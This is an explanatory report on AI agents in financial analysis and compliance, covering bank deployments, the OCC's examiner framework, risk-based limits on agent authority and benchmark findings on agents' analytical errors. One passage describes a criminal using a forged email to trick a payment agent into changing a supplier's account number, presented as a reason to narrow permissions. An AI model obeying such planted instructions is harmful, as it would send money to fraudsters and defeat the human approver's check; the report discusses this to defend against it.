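# AI agents in financial analysis and compliance: reliability, human review and liability

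## What financial agents do and how firms checked this work before

An AI agent is a language model (software that learns to read and write from large amounts of text) that uses tools such as databases, spreadsheets and payment systems to carry out a task in several steps. Banks, asset managers and insurers now give agents work that junior staff used to do, such as reading company filings, building financial models, closing the books at month-end, checking who a new customer is, and investigating payments that might involve money laundering. Because mistakes in this work can lose money or break the law, firms had ways of checking it long before software could do it. Much of the debate about agents is about how well those checks work when a machine prepares the work.

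### How an agent differs from other software

An agent works through a task in steps, choosing a tool, reading the output and using it to decide what to do next, until it has a result to deliver. A chatbot returns text in response to a question and leaves any further work to the user.

BNY, a New York bank that looks after $59.4 trillion of other institutions' assets, has an agent of this kind to repair payments. Cross-border payments often reach the bank with a missing country code or a garbled address, and staff used to fix thousands of them a day by hand. According to *The making of a frontier firm*, an account by Microsoft, one of BNY's technology suppliers, the agent reads the vendor's address, calls a mapping service to work out whether "York" means the United Kingdom, South Africa or Western Australia, checks the country code, and submits the corrected payment for a person to review.

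BNY had first tried scripts, which required programmers to specify every click on every screen. The scripts kept failing because the bank used a mixture of mainframes and web pages. Rachel Lewis, who leads AI adoption in BNY's operations, told Microsoft that maintaining the scripts took so much effort that staff "were effectively doing two jobs instead of one".

A script does the same thing every time, which works well as long as its author foresaw the case. Marco Argenti, chief information officer at Goldman Sachs, argues in American Banker's *Goldman equips AI agents to do trade accounting, onboarding* that unforeseen cases are why banks still employ thousands of people on work that looks like rule-following. For example, a driving licence may be about to expire, or a customer's spouse may turn out to own part of the same company and so need a separate identity check. Argenti describes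 a bank with hundreds of millions of transactions a day, 1% of which do not fit the rules, which would mean a million or more exceptions a day. Goldman is keeping its rules systems and wants agents to handle the cases those systems don't cover.

A statistical model such as a credit score takes a fixed set of inputs (income, debts, payment history) and returns one number, an estimate of how likely the borrower is to default. The same inputs give the same number, and anyone with records of old loans can compare the predictions with which borrowers defaulted. An agent is more useful than a score but much harder to test, because it produces a memo, a ledger entry or a changed record, and may take different steps each time it runs.

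### The parts of an agent and the work it does

In May 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released ten agent templates for financial firms. According to Anthropic's *Agents for financial services*, each template combines instructions, data connections and helper agents, and a firm adapts it to its own policies and approval steps.

Anthropic calls the instructions "skills". A skill for credit memos, for example, contains the firm's template, required disclosures and formatting. *Claude for the financial industry*, Anthropic's deployment guide, says that staff can write a simple skill without code. Connectors let the model query a data provider's system directly, so nobody has to upload a copy. This matters to firms with strict rules on where data may be stored and who may see it. The helper agents, or "subagents", are additional Claude models that the main agent calls for narrower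 jobs, such as choosing comparable companies for a valuation or checking the method.

The same template can run beside an analyst or on its own. As an add-on to desktop software, it works with an analyst, who might provide a list of target companies and get back a spreadsheet, a slide deck and a covering note. On Anthropic's cloud service, it runs unattended, for example every night or across a whole book of deals, with separate permissions for each tool and an audit log that records the data the agent read, the tools it called, what it produced and who approved it. Anthropic says that in both settings users review and approve the work before it reaches a client, goes into a filing or leads to any action. An agent can therefore run unattended without having the authority to act on its results, a distinction that is often blurred in claims about "autonomous" agents in finance.

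Most of the ten templates do analysis, meaning work that helps someone form a view of a company, a client or an investment. Separate templates draft pitchbooks for client meetings, prepare briefs ahead of calls, read earnings reports, build financial models, follow market news and check valuations. For example, if a retailer published its quarterly results, the agent would read the filing and the call transcript, enter the new revenue and margin in the analyst's spreadsheet, and flag that management now plans 25 new stores, down from 40. The analyst would then decide whether that changes the recommendation.

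Reporting work keeps the firm's own books accurate. The templates for this work reconcile ledger accounts, run the month-end checklist and review financial statements for consistency. Suppose the ledger shows $1,204,500 in an account and the bank statement shows $1,240,500. The $36,000 difference is divisible by nine, which suggests that someone swapped two digits. The agent finds the entry, drafts a correction and leaves it for an accountant to post.

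Only one template, the KYC screener, does compliance work, although compliance has some of the largest teams of human checkers. KYC ("know your customer") is the legal duty to establish who a customer is, who owns it and what risk it carries. In a third invented case, a company applies for an account. The agent collects the registry extract and the owners' passports, finds that a 30% shareholder is itself a foreign company with no ownership papers on file, and refers the gap to a compliance officer. The other large part of compliance work is investigating money-laundering alerts. FIS, a banking software supplier, is building an agent for this with Anthropic.

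### The checks that came before agents

Under the maker-checker rule, one person prepares a transaction or document and another approves it. For example, a clerk enters a payment and a supervisor releases it, and the payment system blocks any one login from doing both. The rule catches mistakes, and it deters theft because a thief needs an accomplice. An agent can easily serve as the maker. BNY gives each of its larger agents, which it calls "digital employees", a login, a number in the staff directory and a human supervisor who assigns tasks and reviews output. The separate login lets the payment system distinguish the agent's entries from the supervisor's and stop either of them from both entering and releasing a payment.

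Maker-checker governs a single item. Across the whole firm, banks divide responsibility among three lines of defence. The first is the business that does the work and owns the risk. The second is the risk and compliance departments, which set limits and challenge the business. The third is internal audit, which tests whether everyone else does what they claim and reports to the board. An agent has no line of its own, so the department that uses it answers for its mistakes. Deutsche Bank already applies this idea to software. PYMNTS's *Goldman Benches Its Vibe Coders While BNY Lets Everyone Build* (2026) reports that more than 15,000 of the bank's developers have AI coding assistants and that the bank holds each developer responsible for the code they commit. The division is harder to apply when a compliance department runs an agent itself, because the usual challenger is then the operator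 and someone outside that team has to challenge the work.

Model validation is the most technical of the older checks. People other than the model's builders test whether it is sound and fit for its purpose, both before the firm relies on it and while it is in use. Testing a credit-scoring model is fairly straightforward. Validators run it on past loans, compare predicted with actual defaults, and repeat the comparison as new loans come in.

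This procedure suits agents badly because there is often no single number to compare, and the supplier may change the underlying model after the bank has tested it. Indranil Bandyopadhyay, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told American Banker that banks should nonetheless treat language models with the rigour they apply to any quantitative model, and warned that a supplier's update could disrupt operations. Bandyopadhyay also said that some tasks in trade accounting are easy to verify. If an agent extracts a settlement amount from a document, an ordinary program can compare it with the ledger, but no such program exists for checking the judgement in a credit memo. According to Microsoft, BNY addresses these problems with a sixteen-step process of review boards, compliance gates and model-risk evaluations between an idea and a working agent.

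Two arrangements for human oversight of agents developed from these practices. Under prior approval, which the industry calls "human-in-the-loop", a person reviews and approves each output or action before anyone uses or executes it, as in maker-checker, with the agent as the maker. Under live monitoring, or "human-on-the-loop", the agent acts without approval while a person watches and has the authority and practical ability to step in. The practical ability is harder to provide than the authority. For example, a supervisor who sees that a payment left the bank ten minutes ago may have the authority to intervene but no way to get the money back.

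BNY's published examples use prior approval. Its payments agent submits each repair to a person for approval. Another agent handles emails from clients asking why a transfer has not settled. It gauges the urgency, pulls records from several systems and drafts a reply for a human manager to approve. In addition to these approvals, supervisors have a live dashboard of volumes, cycle times, missed transactions and approval outcomes.

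### What banks have in use in late 2026

Banks and their suppliers have made many announcements about AI agents. It helps to distinguish between announcements, pilots (limited trials on real work) and production, where an agent does part of the daily job.

Goldman Sachs's plans to use agents for trade accounting and client onboarding attracted much of the attention. According to OODA Loop's *Goldman Sachs is tapping Anthropic’s AI model to automate accounting, compliance roles*, by February 2026 Anthropic engineers had been working inside the bank for six months, the agents were "in the early stages", and Argenti expected to launch them "soon" but gave no date. He has also said that people working with agents could handle five to ten times as many cases, but this is a forecast and should not be used in a business case. Goldman has since grown more cautious about a related use of AI. By November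 it had restricted AI coding tools largely to engineers and quantitative specialists, after earlier encouraging bankers and traders to build their own applications.

BNY has more agents in production and has published more numbers. It had over 100 digital employees according to Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025), 134 alongside some 48,100 human staff according to InvestmentNews' *BNY, Goldman double down on tech with 'digital employees' and AI agents* (2026), and roughly 140 according to PYMNTS's *BNY’s AI Strategy Signals a New Era of Platform Banking* (2026). Agents at other firms do narrower jobs or are still in preparation. Barclays runs 120,000 client emails a day through Claude, according to PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work* (2026). Like BNY, the Singapore bank DBS uses agents in the back office but limits their autonomy,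 according to PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026).

| Firm and work | Stage | Published figures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs: trade accounting, client onboarding | In development (February 2026) | Forecasts only | OODA Loop, American Banker |
| BNY: payment repair | Production | Validation down from five or six minutes to under 30 seconds; open payment investigations down nearly 80% | Microsoft |
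| BNY: onboarding and compliance | Production | Onboarding over 20% faster; compliance cases resolved over 30% faster | PYMNTS |
| Barclays: client emails | Production | 120,000 emails a day | PYMNTS |
| AIG (insurer): underwriting | Early rollout | Reviews more than five times faster; data accuracy up from 75% to over 90% | Anthropic |
| Commonwealth Bank of Australia: fraud prevention, customer service | Announced | None | Anthropic |

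Nearly all of these figures measure speed or volume. Only AIG's measures accuracy, and although just over 90% is much better than 75%, it could still leave almost one data item in ten wrong. The figures come from the firms themselves or from companies that sell to them. It is also unclear whether the 30 seconds for BNY's payment repairs include the time a person takes to approve the correction.

In *An agentic bank?*, an October 2026 article for the trade publication Risk.net, Alexander and Xiao urged readers to be skeptical of such claims because adoption has no clear definition and firms have no clear way to gauge the return on their investment.

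BNY's numbers support the complaint about definitions. Each of its digital employees is a "super agent" that combines several agents, so the total depends on what counts as one agent. The trade site Banking Dive puts it at "hundreds". BNY reported around 220 "enterprise AI solutions" in April 2026 and more than 400 "AI-enabled solutions" in November. The total may have nearly doubled in seven months, or the later label may cover more. Estrada (2026), in *BNY skipped the ‘tokenmaxxing’ craze. Here’s what AI metrics it tracks instead*, reports that 25% of BNY's client onboarding is "AI-supported" and that AI reviews roughly 70% of its restricted-party screening, which compares payments with lists of people and firms the bank is barred from dealing with. "Supported" could mean that an agent assembles the whole file or that it fills in one form. Anthropic's statement that the ten largest banks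 in the Fortune 500 use Claude is even vaguer, since it would cover a bank whose programmers use Claude to write code.

Survey results differ for the same reason. Banking Dive cites a June report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those gave them autonomy. In an American Banker survey cited in EMARKETER's *BNY partners with Google Cloud on AI agents*, 18% of bankers said their bank was actively deploying agents and 33% said it was piloting them. Nvidia, the chipmaker, reported that 42% of financial firms were "using or assessing" agents. The three surveys covered different people and questions, so their results don't contradict each other. None of these percentages shows how many banks let an agent act without prior approval.

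The return is even harder to measure. BNY's revenue per employee rose about 19%, from $338,000 in 2022 to $401,000 in 2025, and its pre-tax income per employee rose about 44%. Estrada attributes these gains to AI, which may explain some of them, but the period begins before ChatGPT came out, and a custody bank's income also depends on interest rates and asset prices. Dermot McDonogh, BNY's chief financial officer, describes the gain as extra capacity with the same footprint, which is plausible but means the return can't be measured in saved salaries.

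For firms at the pilot stage, Anthropic's guide suggests measuring how long a job takes before and after the agent is introduced, and how often users keep the agent's draft without a meaningful rewrite. Both are easy to collect. However, the rate of kept drafts goes up both when the drafts get better and when people stop reading them closely. To tell these apart, a firm has to check a sample of the kept drafts against the source documents.

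## Deciding which tasks an agent may do and with what authority

Before piloting an agent, a firm has to decide which tasks the agent may do and what it may do without approval. The best basis for that decision is the harm an error could do. Model quality matters, but as Cao argues in *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions* (2026), a bank also has to settle the limits of delegation, the consequences of errors and who can step in.

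Putting harm first is practical because a firm knows before launch roughly what it would cost to pay the wrong supplier. It doesn't know how often the agent will do so, and any estimate may go out of date when the developer updates the model, while a classification based on harm still applies.

Because risk is probability times harm, a method that ignores the quality of the model will overstate the risk of good ones. The firm can account for this later by relaxing review on a task it has already classified, once there is evidence of a low error rate. If the model's reputation counts towards the classification itself, an agent with excellent test scores might start making payments before anyone has tested it on payments.

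### The OCC's framework and its status

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the US, takes a similar approach in a framework for its examiners. It issued the framework on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The OCC uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, following an executive order of 29 September that, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaced the term "artificial intelligence".

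The OCC suggests that a bank's controls could tighten as the potential consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. A bank may classify each use by those consequences, by how much agency it hands over and by the degree of human oversight, "rather than the technical sophistication" of the system. The OCC's example is a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions, which could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. (The OCC uses "agent" broadly here, since a rules-based agent need not contain a language model.)

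Suppose a fifty-line program pays any invoice under $5,000 that has a valid order number. Someone who gets a list of order numbers could make it pay out a large sum over a weekend. An advanced model that drafts notes for an analyst can go wrong in subtler ways, but nothing leaves the bank until the analyst acts on a note.

The OCC's framework does not bind banks. The OCC wrote it to help examiners and phrased most of its remarks about banks with "may" or "could". It does not expect banks to assess their own AI with the framework, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Under the OCC's general rule on supervisory guidance, "non-compliance" with guidance is also not a ground for an enforcement action or for a "matter requiring attention", the formal criticism that examiners issue. Examiners may still cite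 guidance as an example of sound practice, and the underlying laws apply whatever technology the bank uses. A bank can therefore classify its agents some other way, but it should expect examiners to ask about the topics the framework covers.

The OCC also tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk category. An agent that misdirects a payment adds to the bank's operational risk, and one that refuses loans unlawfully adds to its compliance risk, so the bank's existing risk management should cover both. Examiners should adjust their work to the bank's size and to what its agents do, which matters for a community bank whose only agent answers emails. The framework mainly concerns generative and agentic AI, because the OCC's model-risk guidance of April 2026 deals with older kinds of model.

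### What makes one use riskier than another

*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a client alert by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists the factors a bank might weigh: the consequence of the decision, reversibility, customer and financial impact, autonomy, data sensitivity, explainability, provenance, scope of permissions, and interdependencies with other systems. The examples that follow are invented.

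Consequence is what happens if the output is wrong and somebody relies on it. Reversibility is whether the firm can correct the error afterwards, which usually depends on when somebody notices it. An accountant can cancel a wrong ledger entry with a correcting one before the books close, but once the firm has published its results, the same mistake may force it to restate them. Many errors have a similar deadline, and the firm should compare it with how long its staff usually take to notice such an error.

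Customer and financial impact covers who bears the loss and how it adds up. An agent can repeat a small mistake thousands of times. If it wrongly charges a $4 fee on 1% of 50,000 accounts each month, the firm overcharges 500 customers a total of $2,000 a month, a trivial sum for a bank. But after a year, staff have to trace and refund 6,000 wrong charges and explain them to a regulator.

Autonomy is how much an agent does before a person checks its work. The scope of its permissions is whatever its login allows, intended or not. An agent that submits every payment for approval has little autonomy, but its login may also let it edit suppliers' bank details. A criminal might then use a forged email to trick it into changing an account number, and the person approving the next payment would see a familiar supplier's name and a correct amount. This is why, as Morrison Foerster notes, a bank may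 treat broad permissions and tool access as part of its exposure to cyberattack.

Permissions are also one of the easiest things to change. If an agent may pay up to $2,000 at a time, makes 30 payments an hour and runs for four hours before anyone checks, it can lose at most $2,000 × 30 × 4 = $240,000. A daily limit of $20,000 cuts that maximum by more than 90%, even if the model makes the same mistakes.

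Data sensitivity matters even when an agent only reads. A research agent with access to a takeover team's files could put confidential facts into a note for someone who trades shares. Provenance, meaning where the model and its data came from, also matters because a firm that doesn't know it can't tell what a supplier's change might affect.

Explainability is whether the firm can work out why the agent produced a given result. It matters little when an agent corrects an address, because anyone can look up the right one, but it matters a lot for loan refusals, because US law entitles a refused applicant to the specific reasons. An agent can write down reasons, but they may not be the ones that produced the refusal.

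Interdependencies are easy to miss because the harm appears in someone else's system. If an agent's risk rating for a new customer also sets the thresholds for monitoring that customer's payments, one wrong rating could weaken the monitoring for years.

The factors can conflict, so a firm needs a rule for combining them. Averaging is a bad rule because several mild factors could offset one irreversible loss. Classifying each use by its worst factor is safer, but almost everything a bank does involves sensitive data, so nearly every use would fall in the top class and the classification would be useless. A reasonable compromise is to let consequence and reversibility set the class, and to let the other factors raise it but never lower it. Tighter permissions would then lower the class only when they make the worst error smaller, as the daily limit does. The OCC's framework includes an illustrative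 method for sorting uses into risk tiers, which banks may adopt or ignore.

### The statement of permitted use

The firm should write its decision down before launch, and revise it after any material change. Morrison Foerster list what a bank may document: what the agent is and isn't for, who or what may start it, the data and systems it may reach, the actions it may take, and the circumstances that call for human review or suspension. The bank's inventory of AI systems can then link these limits to an owner. For an invented agent that prepares supplier payments, the statement might look like this:

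| Entry | What the firm writes |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Match invoices to orders and delivery records, and draft payments for approval |
| Forbidden uses | Adding suppliers, changing bank details, paying staff or customers |
| Who or what may start it | The invoice system, when a new invoice arrives; never an email |
| Data | Invoices, orders, delivery records, the approved-supplier file |
| Tools | Read access to those records; permission to draft a payment but not to release it |
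| Owner | The head of accounts payable, by name |
| Triggers for extra review | The supplier changed its bank details in the last 30 days; the invoice exceeds the order by more than 2% |
| Triggers for suspension | A draft payment to an account outside the supplier file; an update to the model that the firm has not tested |

An agent's login should not have permission to do anything the agent is forbidden to do. A language model may fail to follow an instruction not to change bank details, but if the login has no permission to change them, the agent can't do so through that login, however badly it misreads its instructions.

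Each agent's owner should be a person. The American Banker opinion piece *regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* proposes testing whether a bank could tell its regulators tomorrow, without first making a phone call, who is accountable for each agent in its critical processes, "not the committee, not the function, the human". This test is demanding for a bank with over a hundred agents, but it is fair because a committee that meets monthly can't switch off an agent that starts misbehaving between meetings.

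Triggers for suspending an agent need to be observable events, such as one draft payment to an unknown account. With a trigger such as "performance deteriorates", the owner has to argue about whether it has, usually while under pressure to keep the agent running. The firm also needs another way to get the work done during a suspension. If it has already moved the six clerks who used to process invoices to other work, the owner will hesitate to suspend the agent, and suspending it will leave suppliers unpaid.

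### Five tasks classified

The following classification is an invented example for a mid-sized bank. "Worst plausible error" means the worst error that the agent's permissions allow and that has a realistic cause, such as a misread document or a forged email.

| Task | Worst plausible error | Can the bank undo it? | Authority granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal research summary | The agent reports that a company's debt fell when it rose, and an analyst bases a recommendation on this | Yes, until someone trades or advises a client on it | Write and share within the team without approval; the analyst checks any figure before using it |
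| Figure for a regulatory return | The bank overstates its capital to its supervisor | Partly; it can file a correction, but the supervisor may already have relied on the figure | Prepare the figure; a person traces it to the ledger and approves it before filing |
| Closing a money-laundering alert | The agent closes a true case, and the bank never files a suspicious activity report | Rarely; an investigator could reopen the alert but has no reason to look | Gather evidence and recommend; an investigator closes the alert |
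| Loan refusal | The agent refuses many creditworthy applicants for an unlawful reason | Partly; the bank can reconsider, but an applicant may have lost the house | Assemble the file and draft a recommendation; a credit officer decides and confirms the reasons |
| Supplier payment | The bank pays a criminal posing as a supplier | Rarely, once the recipient has moved the money | Draft the payment; a person releases it |

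Of the five tasks, the research summary probably needs the most capable model, yet it gets the lightest control. A person has to approve every supplier payment, even though a script could make them. These examples apply the OCC's comparison between the drafting model and the simple payment agent to a bank's ordinary work.

An agent's authority over alerts should depend on whether it is escalating or closing them. If it wrongly escalates a harmless alert, an investigator loses perhaps an hour but finds the mistake. If it wrongly closes a true alert, the mistake stays hidden and the illicit transfers continue. The bank could therefore let the agent escalate alerts on its own but leave closing them to people. This only helps if the agent escalates selectively, because escalating every alert does nothing to sort them.

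Loans have a similar asymmetry. A wrong approval mostly costs the bank money, although it can also hurt a borrower who can't repay, while a wrong refusal hurts the applicant. A bank might therefore let an agent approve small loans within fixed limits well before it lets one refuse anybody. This doesn't fully solve the problem of unlawful refusals, because an agent that approves some applicants in a minute and sends others to a credit officer with a three-week queue is still treating them differently. The bank would have to check whom the agent sends to the queue.

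"A figure for a regulatory return" is too broad a class. An error in the bank's capital ratio could mislead its supervisor about whether the bank is sound, while an error in the number of branches would probably lead only to a routine query. A bank with hundreds of such figures would do better to classify each one separately, or at least to pick out the twenty or so that matter most.

These grants of authority are starting points. According to Morrison Foerster, the level of human involvement may depend on volume as well as consequence, autonomy and reversibility. If the bank pays 4,000 small invoices a day, prior approval of each one may become a formality. The bank could then let the agent make small payments to long-standing suppliers under live monitoring, with a daily limit, and keep prior approval for the rest.

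### When an internal draft becomes final

The OCC gives a model limited to internal drafting as an example of a less risky use. The risk stays low only while that limit holds, and a firm can start using the model for other work without anyone deciding to allow it.

In an invented example, a property-lending team's agent writes a weekly note on the team's borrowers, including the share of each building that has tenants. The team marks the note "internal draft" and gives it the same light control as the research summary. In March, a colleague in the risk department copies the occupancy figures into a paper for the board. By June, the finance department is using them to estimate loan losses, and the estimate goes into a regulatory return. Nobody has changed the agent's model, instructions or permissions, but the occupancy figures, which needed no approval in January, now need prior approval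 that nobody is giving.

Classifying the note again in June would give the right answer, because an error now has greater consequences and the use of the figures in other systems is visible. A firm that classifies only at launch would miss these changes, and the agent's audit log wouldn't help much, because the figures were copied after the agent had finished its work.

The label "internal draft" is part of the trouble because it covers both a note that one analyst reads and throws away and a figure that three departments copy. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025), a research centre at the London School of Economics, describes how category errors build up unnoticed in financial supervision. In the early 2000s, the market and regulators for a time treated the similarly broad category of AAA-rated debt as low risk, whether it was sound corporate debt or a slice of repackaged lower-ranking debt.

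A firm's statement of permitted use can name the note's readers and treat a new reader as a material change, although this relies on the new reader telling someone. Internal audit could check more reliably by taking ten figures from the latest board paper each quarter and tracing each to its source. If any came from an agent's draft that nobody had checked, the firm would know that people were using the draft as finished work.

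The firm can also require a named person to approve a draft before anyone uses it as final. The OCC did something similar with its own framework, which it prepared with the help of AI. It notes that a human reviewed, edited and approved the document. In the invented case, this rule would have made the colleague in the risk department responsible for the occupancy figures in March. The rule would have worked only if that colleague had checked the figures against the tenancy records, and people tend to assume that a colleague's figures are correct.

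The safest option is to classify the note from the start by its most serious likely use. Somebody would then have to check every figure every week, including those nobody uses. This is probably worthwhile for a short table of occupancy rates that other departments clearly need, but probably not for three pages of commentary on the property market.

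## Financial analysis and reporting: how agents work and where they go wrong

To report a figure such as a company's debt or a building's occupancy, an analyst has to find the right document, copy out the numbers, adjust them, do the calculation and write up the result with its sources. An agent follows the same steps and can make a mistake at any of them. Most of its mistakes produce a plausible number, so a reader is unlikely to notice them without checking the source.

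### Finding the filing and extracting the figures

OpenAI describes a typical setup in its account of Model ML, a company that automates work for finance teams. An agent reconciles the evidence, runs the calculations and delivers spreadsheets and slides with traceable sources.

Vals AI's *Finance Agent* (2026), a benchmark for comparing models, includes a record of one such job. Claude Opus 4.7 had to build a discounted cash flow model, which values a company by forecasting its future cash and converting it into today's money. In 12 turns it pulled market data, downloaded two filings, extracted the inputs, ran several batches of calculations and submitted an answer. GPT 5.4 Nano, a smaller model, took 34 turns, and its numbers were close but not accurate enough to earn the points.

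An analyst might ask an agent what a manufacturer is worth at ten times last year's adjusted EBITDA, a measure of operating profit. The agent needs the company's latest annual report, but could confuse it with the previous year's report or a version the company later corrected. Even in the right document, a table may show full-year figures beside nine-month figures. Because a company's figures for neighbouring periods are often similar, a mismatched date or column heading may be the only sign that the agent used the wrong period.

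*Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a model's accuracy depends on the search for relevant passages. It tested models on 7,500 questions about 2,472 filings by 43 companies, first giving each model the passages that held the answer. The best model correctly answered 57% of the questions about a single passage. The best scores for comparing companies, or for following one company over several years, were about 44%. When four of the models were instead given five passages retrieved by a search tool, none scored above 27% on any kind of question. For 57.6% of the questions about several companies, the search did not return evidence on every company.

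These were 2025 models, and the search ran only once. An agent can search again when the first results seem incomplete, so current agents probably do better. The comparison of search methods is still useful. A search for exact words found evidence from the right year 94.3% of the time, compared with 74.7% for a search by meaning, but it was less than half as likely to find evidence on several companies at once. A firm could reduce this trade-off by having its agent filter by company and year before it searches.

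An agent can still misreport a document's contents after retrieving it. In one case that Jiang and colleagues describe, a revenue share fell from 70% in 2022 to 65% in 2023, but the model swapped the years and reported a rise. Another model credited one company with a different company's improvement in liquidity. A third made up the ratios it should have calculated from a balance sheet and reached the opposite conclusion about the trend.

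Unit errors are usually easier to spot than failed database queries. If an agent reads a table in thousands as dollars, the figure is a thousand times too small. The evidence of a failed query is in the audit log. Snorkel AI, a company that builds training data and benchmarks, reports that finance agents struggled with complex queries, invented inputs for their tools, and failed to change course when a tool returned an error. A figure in the note that did not come from a successful tool call is therefore suspect, even if it looks reasonable.

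An agent can also copy every number on the main statement correctly and still give the wrong answer because it missed a footnote. One of Vals AI's questions is whether the health insurer Centene had to pay rebates to policyholders in 2020 or 2025. US insurers owe rebates when they spend less than 80% or 85% of their premiums on medical care, depending on the type of plan. The law applies this minimum to individual plans, so an insurer can owe rebates even when its company-wide ratio is above it. Centene as a whole spent 86.22% in 2020 and 91.92% in 2025, but the notes to its accounts show that it had set aside $294 million for rebates at the end of 2025. The model answer that Vals AI published includes both the company-wide ratios and the $294 million, which an agent that looked only at the ratios would have missed.

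### Adjusting and calculating

EBITDA stands for earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Depreciation and amortisation spread the cost of machines, software and other long-lived purchases over the years a company uses them, so no cash leaves the company when it records these charges. Adjusted EBITDA also leaves out one-off gains and costs, to show what the business earns in an ordinary year. Buyers often value a company at a multiple of adjusted EBITDA.

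Suppose the invented manufacturer reports operating income of $420m, after $80m of depreciation and amortisation and a $35m restructuring charge for closing a plant. Operating income also includes a $20m gain from selling a warehouse. The depreciation and the charge reduced operating income, so the agent should add them back. The gain increased it, so the agent should subtract it:

$420m + $80m + $35m − $20m = $515m

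An agent that adds the $20m gain instead of subtracting it gets $555m rather than $515m. The error is twice the gain because the agent leaves the $20m in and then adds it again. At a multiple of ten, the agent would value the company at $5.55bn instead of $5.15bn. If the company has net debt of $1.15bn, its shares are worth $4bn, and a buyer who relied on the agent would pay $400m, or 10%, too much for them.

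Adding the gain is wrong under any convention, but the treatment of the restructuring charge depends on the firm. If the manufacturer closes a plant every year, some analysts would treat the charge as a normal cost and report $480m. Either number is defensible, but a bank comparing ten companies has to treat them all alike, and an agent without the bank's rule may treat the charge differently from one company to the next.

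A question about the software company Dayforce shows how much accounting knowledge such a choice can require. The agent has to work out whether management's adjusted operating profit for 2024 was too high for someone who counts software development spending as a real cost. The question comes from *BIGFINANCEBENCH* (Wang, Meinhardt et al., 2026), a test that researchers at Rogo, which makes AI for finance, developed with colleagues who have since moved to OpenAI.

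Dayforce started from an operating profit of $104.1m under standard accounting rules and added back $156.6m of share-based pay, $120.0m of amortisation and $29.8m of other items to reach an adjusted profit of $410.5m. It had also capitalised $90.1m of software spending, which means it recorded the spending as an asset to be charged against profit in later years as amortisation. Because management added amortisation back, the software spending was never deducted from adjusted profit. The answer is therefore $410.5m − $90.1m = $320.4m, and management's figure is 28% higher. An agent that saw amortisation in the accounts and assumed the adjusted figure already included the software cost would report no difference.

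The denominator can matter just as much. Centene's 2020 ratio of 86.22% divides medical costs by premium revenue. Dividing by premium and service revenue together gives 83.11%, which is below the 85% minimum and would suggest that the company as a whole owed rebates.

Agents can use a calculator or run code, so arithmetic should rarely be the problem. More often, the agent applies a correct formula to a wrong input, and the mistake carries through every later step. If a valuation has 30 linked steps and an agent has an independent 99% chance of getting each one right, it will get all of them right about 74% of the time (0.99³⁰).

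Some inputs are not in any filing. Analysts commonly value a cash flow that continues indefinitely by dividing next year's amount by the discount rate minus the growth rate. With $100m of cash next year and 3% growth, a discount rate of 9% gives about $1.67bn and a rate of 8% gives $2bn. An agent that picks 8% rather than 9% and doesn't say so adds about $333m to the value without making an arithmetic error.

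### Writing up and citing

Agents often have to combine many sources in one answer. *CryptoAnalystBench* (Eswaran, Golev and colleagues, 2026) examines the errors agents make when they do this, using 198 questions about cryptocurrencies from real users. One question can lead to 10 or 20 tool calls, and the results may disagree or go out of date within hours. The researchers identified seven kinds of error that neither automatic fact checks nor AI graders reliably caught.

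They also distinguish whether a claim has a citation, whether the cited source supports it, and whether that source was the right one to use. The last is the easiest to overlook. If the manufacturer announced operating income of $431m in a press release and corrected it to $420m in its annual report, an agent could still report $431m and cite the press release. The source is real and supports the number, and a reviewer who clicks the link will find the number there, even though it is out of date.

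Company filings change far less often than cryptocurrency prices, so the same errors are probably rarer in ordinary equity research. But a valuation usually also needs a share price, an exchange rate and the latest debt figure, any of which may be out of date. Stale data is much easier to notice in a note that dates each figure, and an agent can add these dates with almost no extra work.

### How well agents do on tests

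Vals AI's Finance Agent v2 benchmark has 927 questions at the level of a second- or third-year investment banking analyst. The published scores come from 450 questions that the company keeps private so that developers can't train their models on them. Each agent has two hours per question and can search filings and the web, query the documents it downloads, look up share prices and use a calculator.

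A panel of three language models grades each answer against a list of weighted checks. Some checks are "dealbreakers", facts or numbers without which the answer is useless, and an answer that fails one gets zero. On 29 October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the highest score, 65.40%. Vals AI also reports how often an answer passes every check. The highest rate is 50.88% in its discussion of the results and 55.79% in its list of changes to the test. By either figure, the best model got something wrong or left something out in more than four answers out of ten. Vals AI has since replaced v2 with v2.1 and no longer tests new models on v2.

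The average conceals large differences between kinds of work:

| Kind of question | Example | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Qualitative analysis | Compare how Walmart, Costco and Target divide their spending between investment, dividends, share buybacks and debt | 83.4% |
| Quantitative analysis | Compare how long Home Depot and Lowe's hold their stock | 81.8% |
| Market analysis | Measure how a company's shares reacted to the sale of a business | 79.7% |
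| Comparable companies | Rank large US banks by how far their capital exceeds the legal minimum | 52.0% |
| Past deals | Extract the prices and EBITDA multiples of recent acquisitions | 49.8% |
| Financial modelling | Build a discounted cash flow model | 34.5% |

Agents do best when they have to find and summarise facts, and worst when they have to build something from those facts. This difference between tasks matters more than the gap between the top models when deciding where to use an agent. Models also differ in price. Muse Spark 1.2 scored 60.60% at $0.77 a question, while the top-scoring model cost $4.38. That saving would matter to a firm that screens thousands of filings every night, but not to one preparing a bid.

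Wang and colleagues grade the whole derivation in BigFinanceBench. Fifty-two finance professionals wrote its 928 questions and broke each answer into steps worth points, such as choosing the right year, finding a line item or applying an adjustment. The best agent earned 58.8% of the points. That is close to the Finance Agent score, but the two scores measure different things. An agent that found every input for the manufacturer's EBITDA but then added the gain would keep most of its points in BigFinanceBench, whereas Vals AI would probably make $515m a dealbreaker and give the answer no points.

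Much of the difference between models in BigFinanceBench arose before they had clean inputs for their calculations. This fits Fin-RATE, where poor retrieval hurt performance more than poor reasoning did. A firm may therefore gain more from better access to documents than from a better model.

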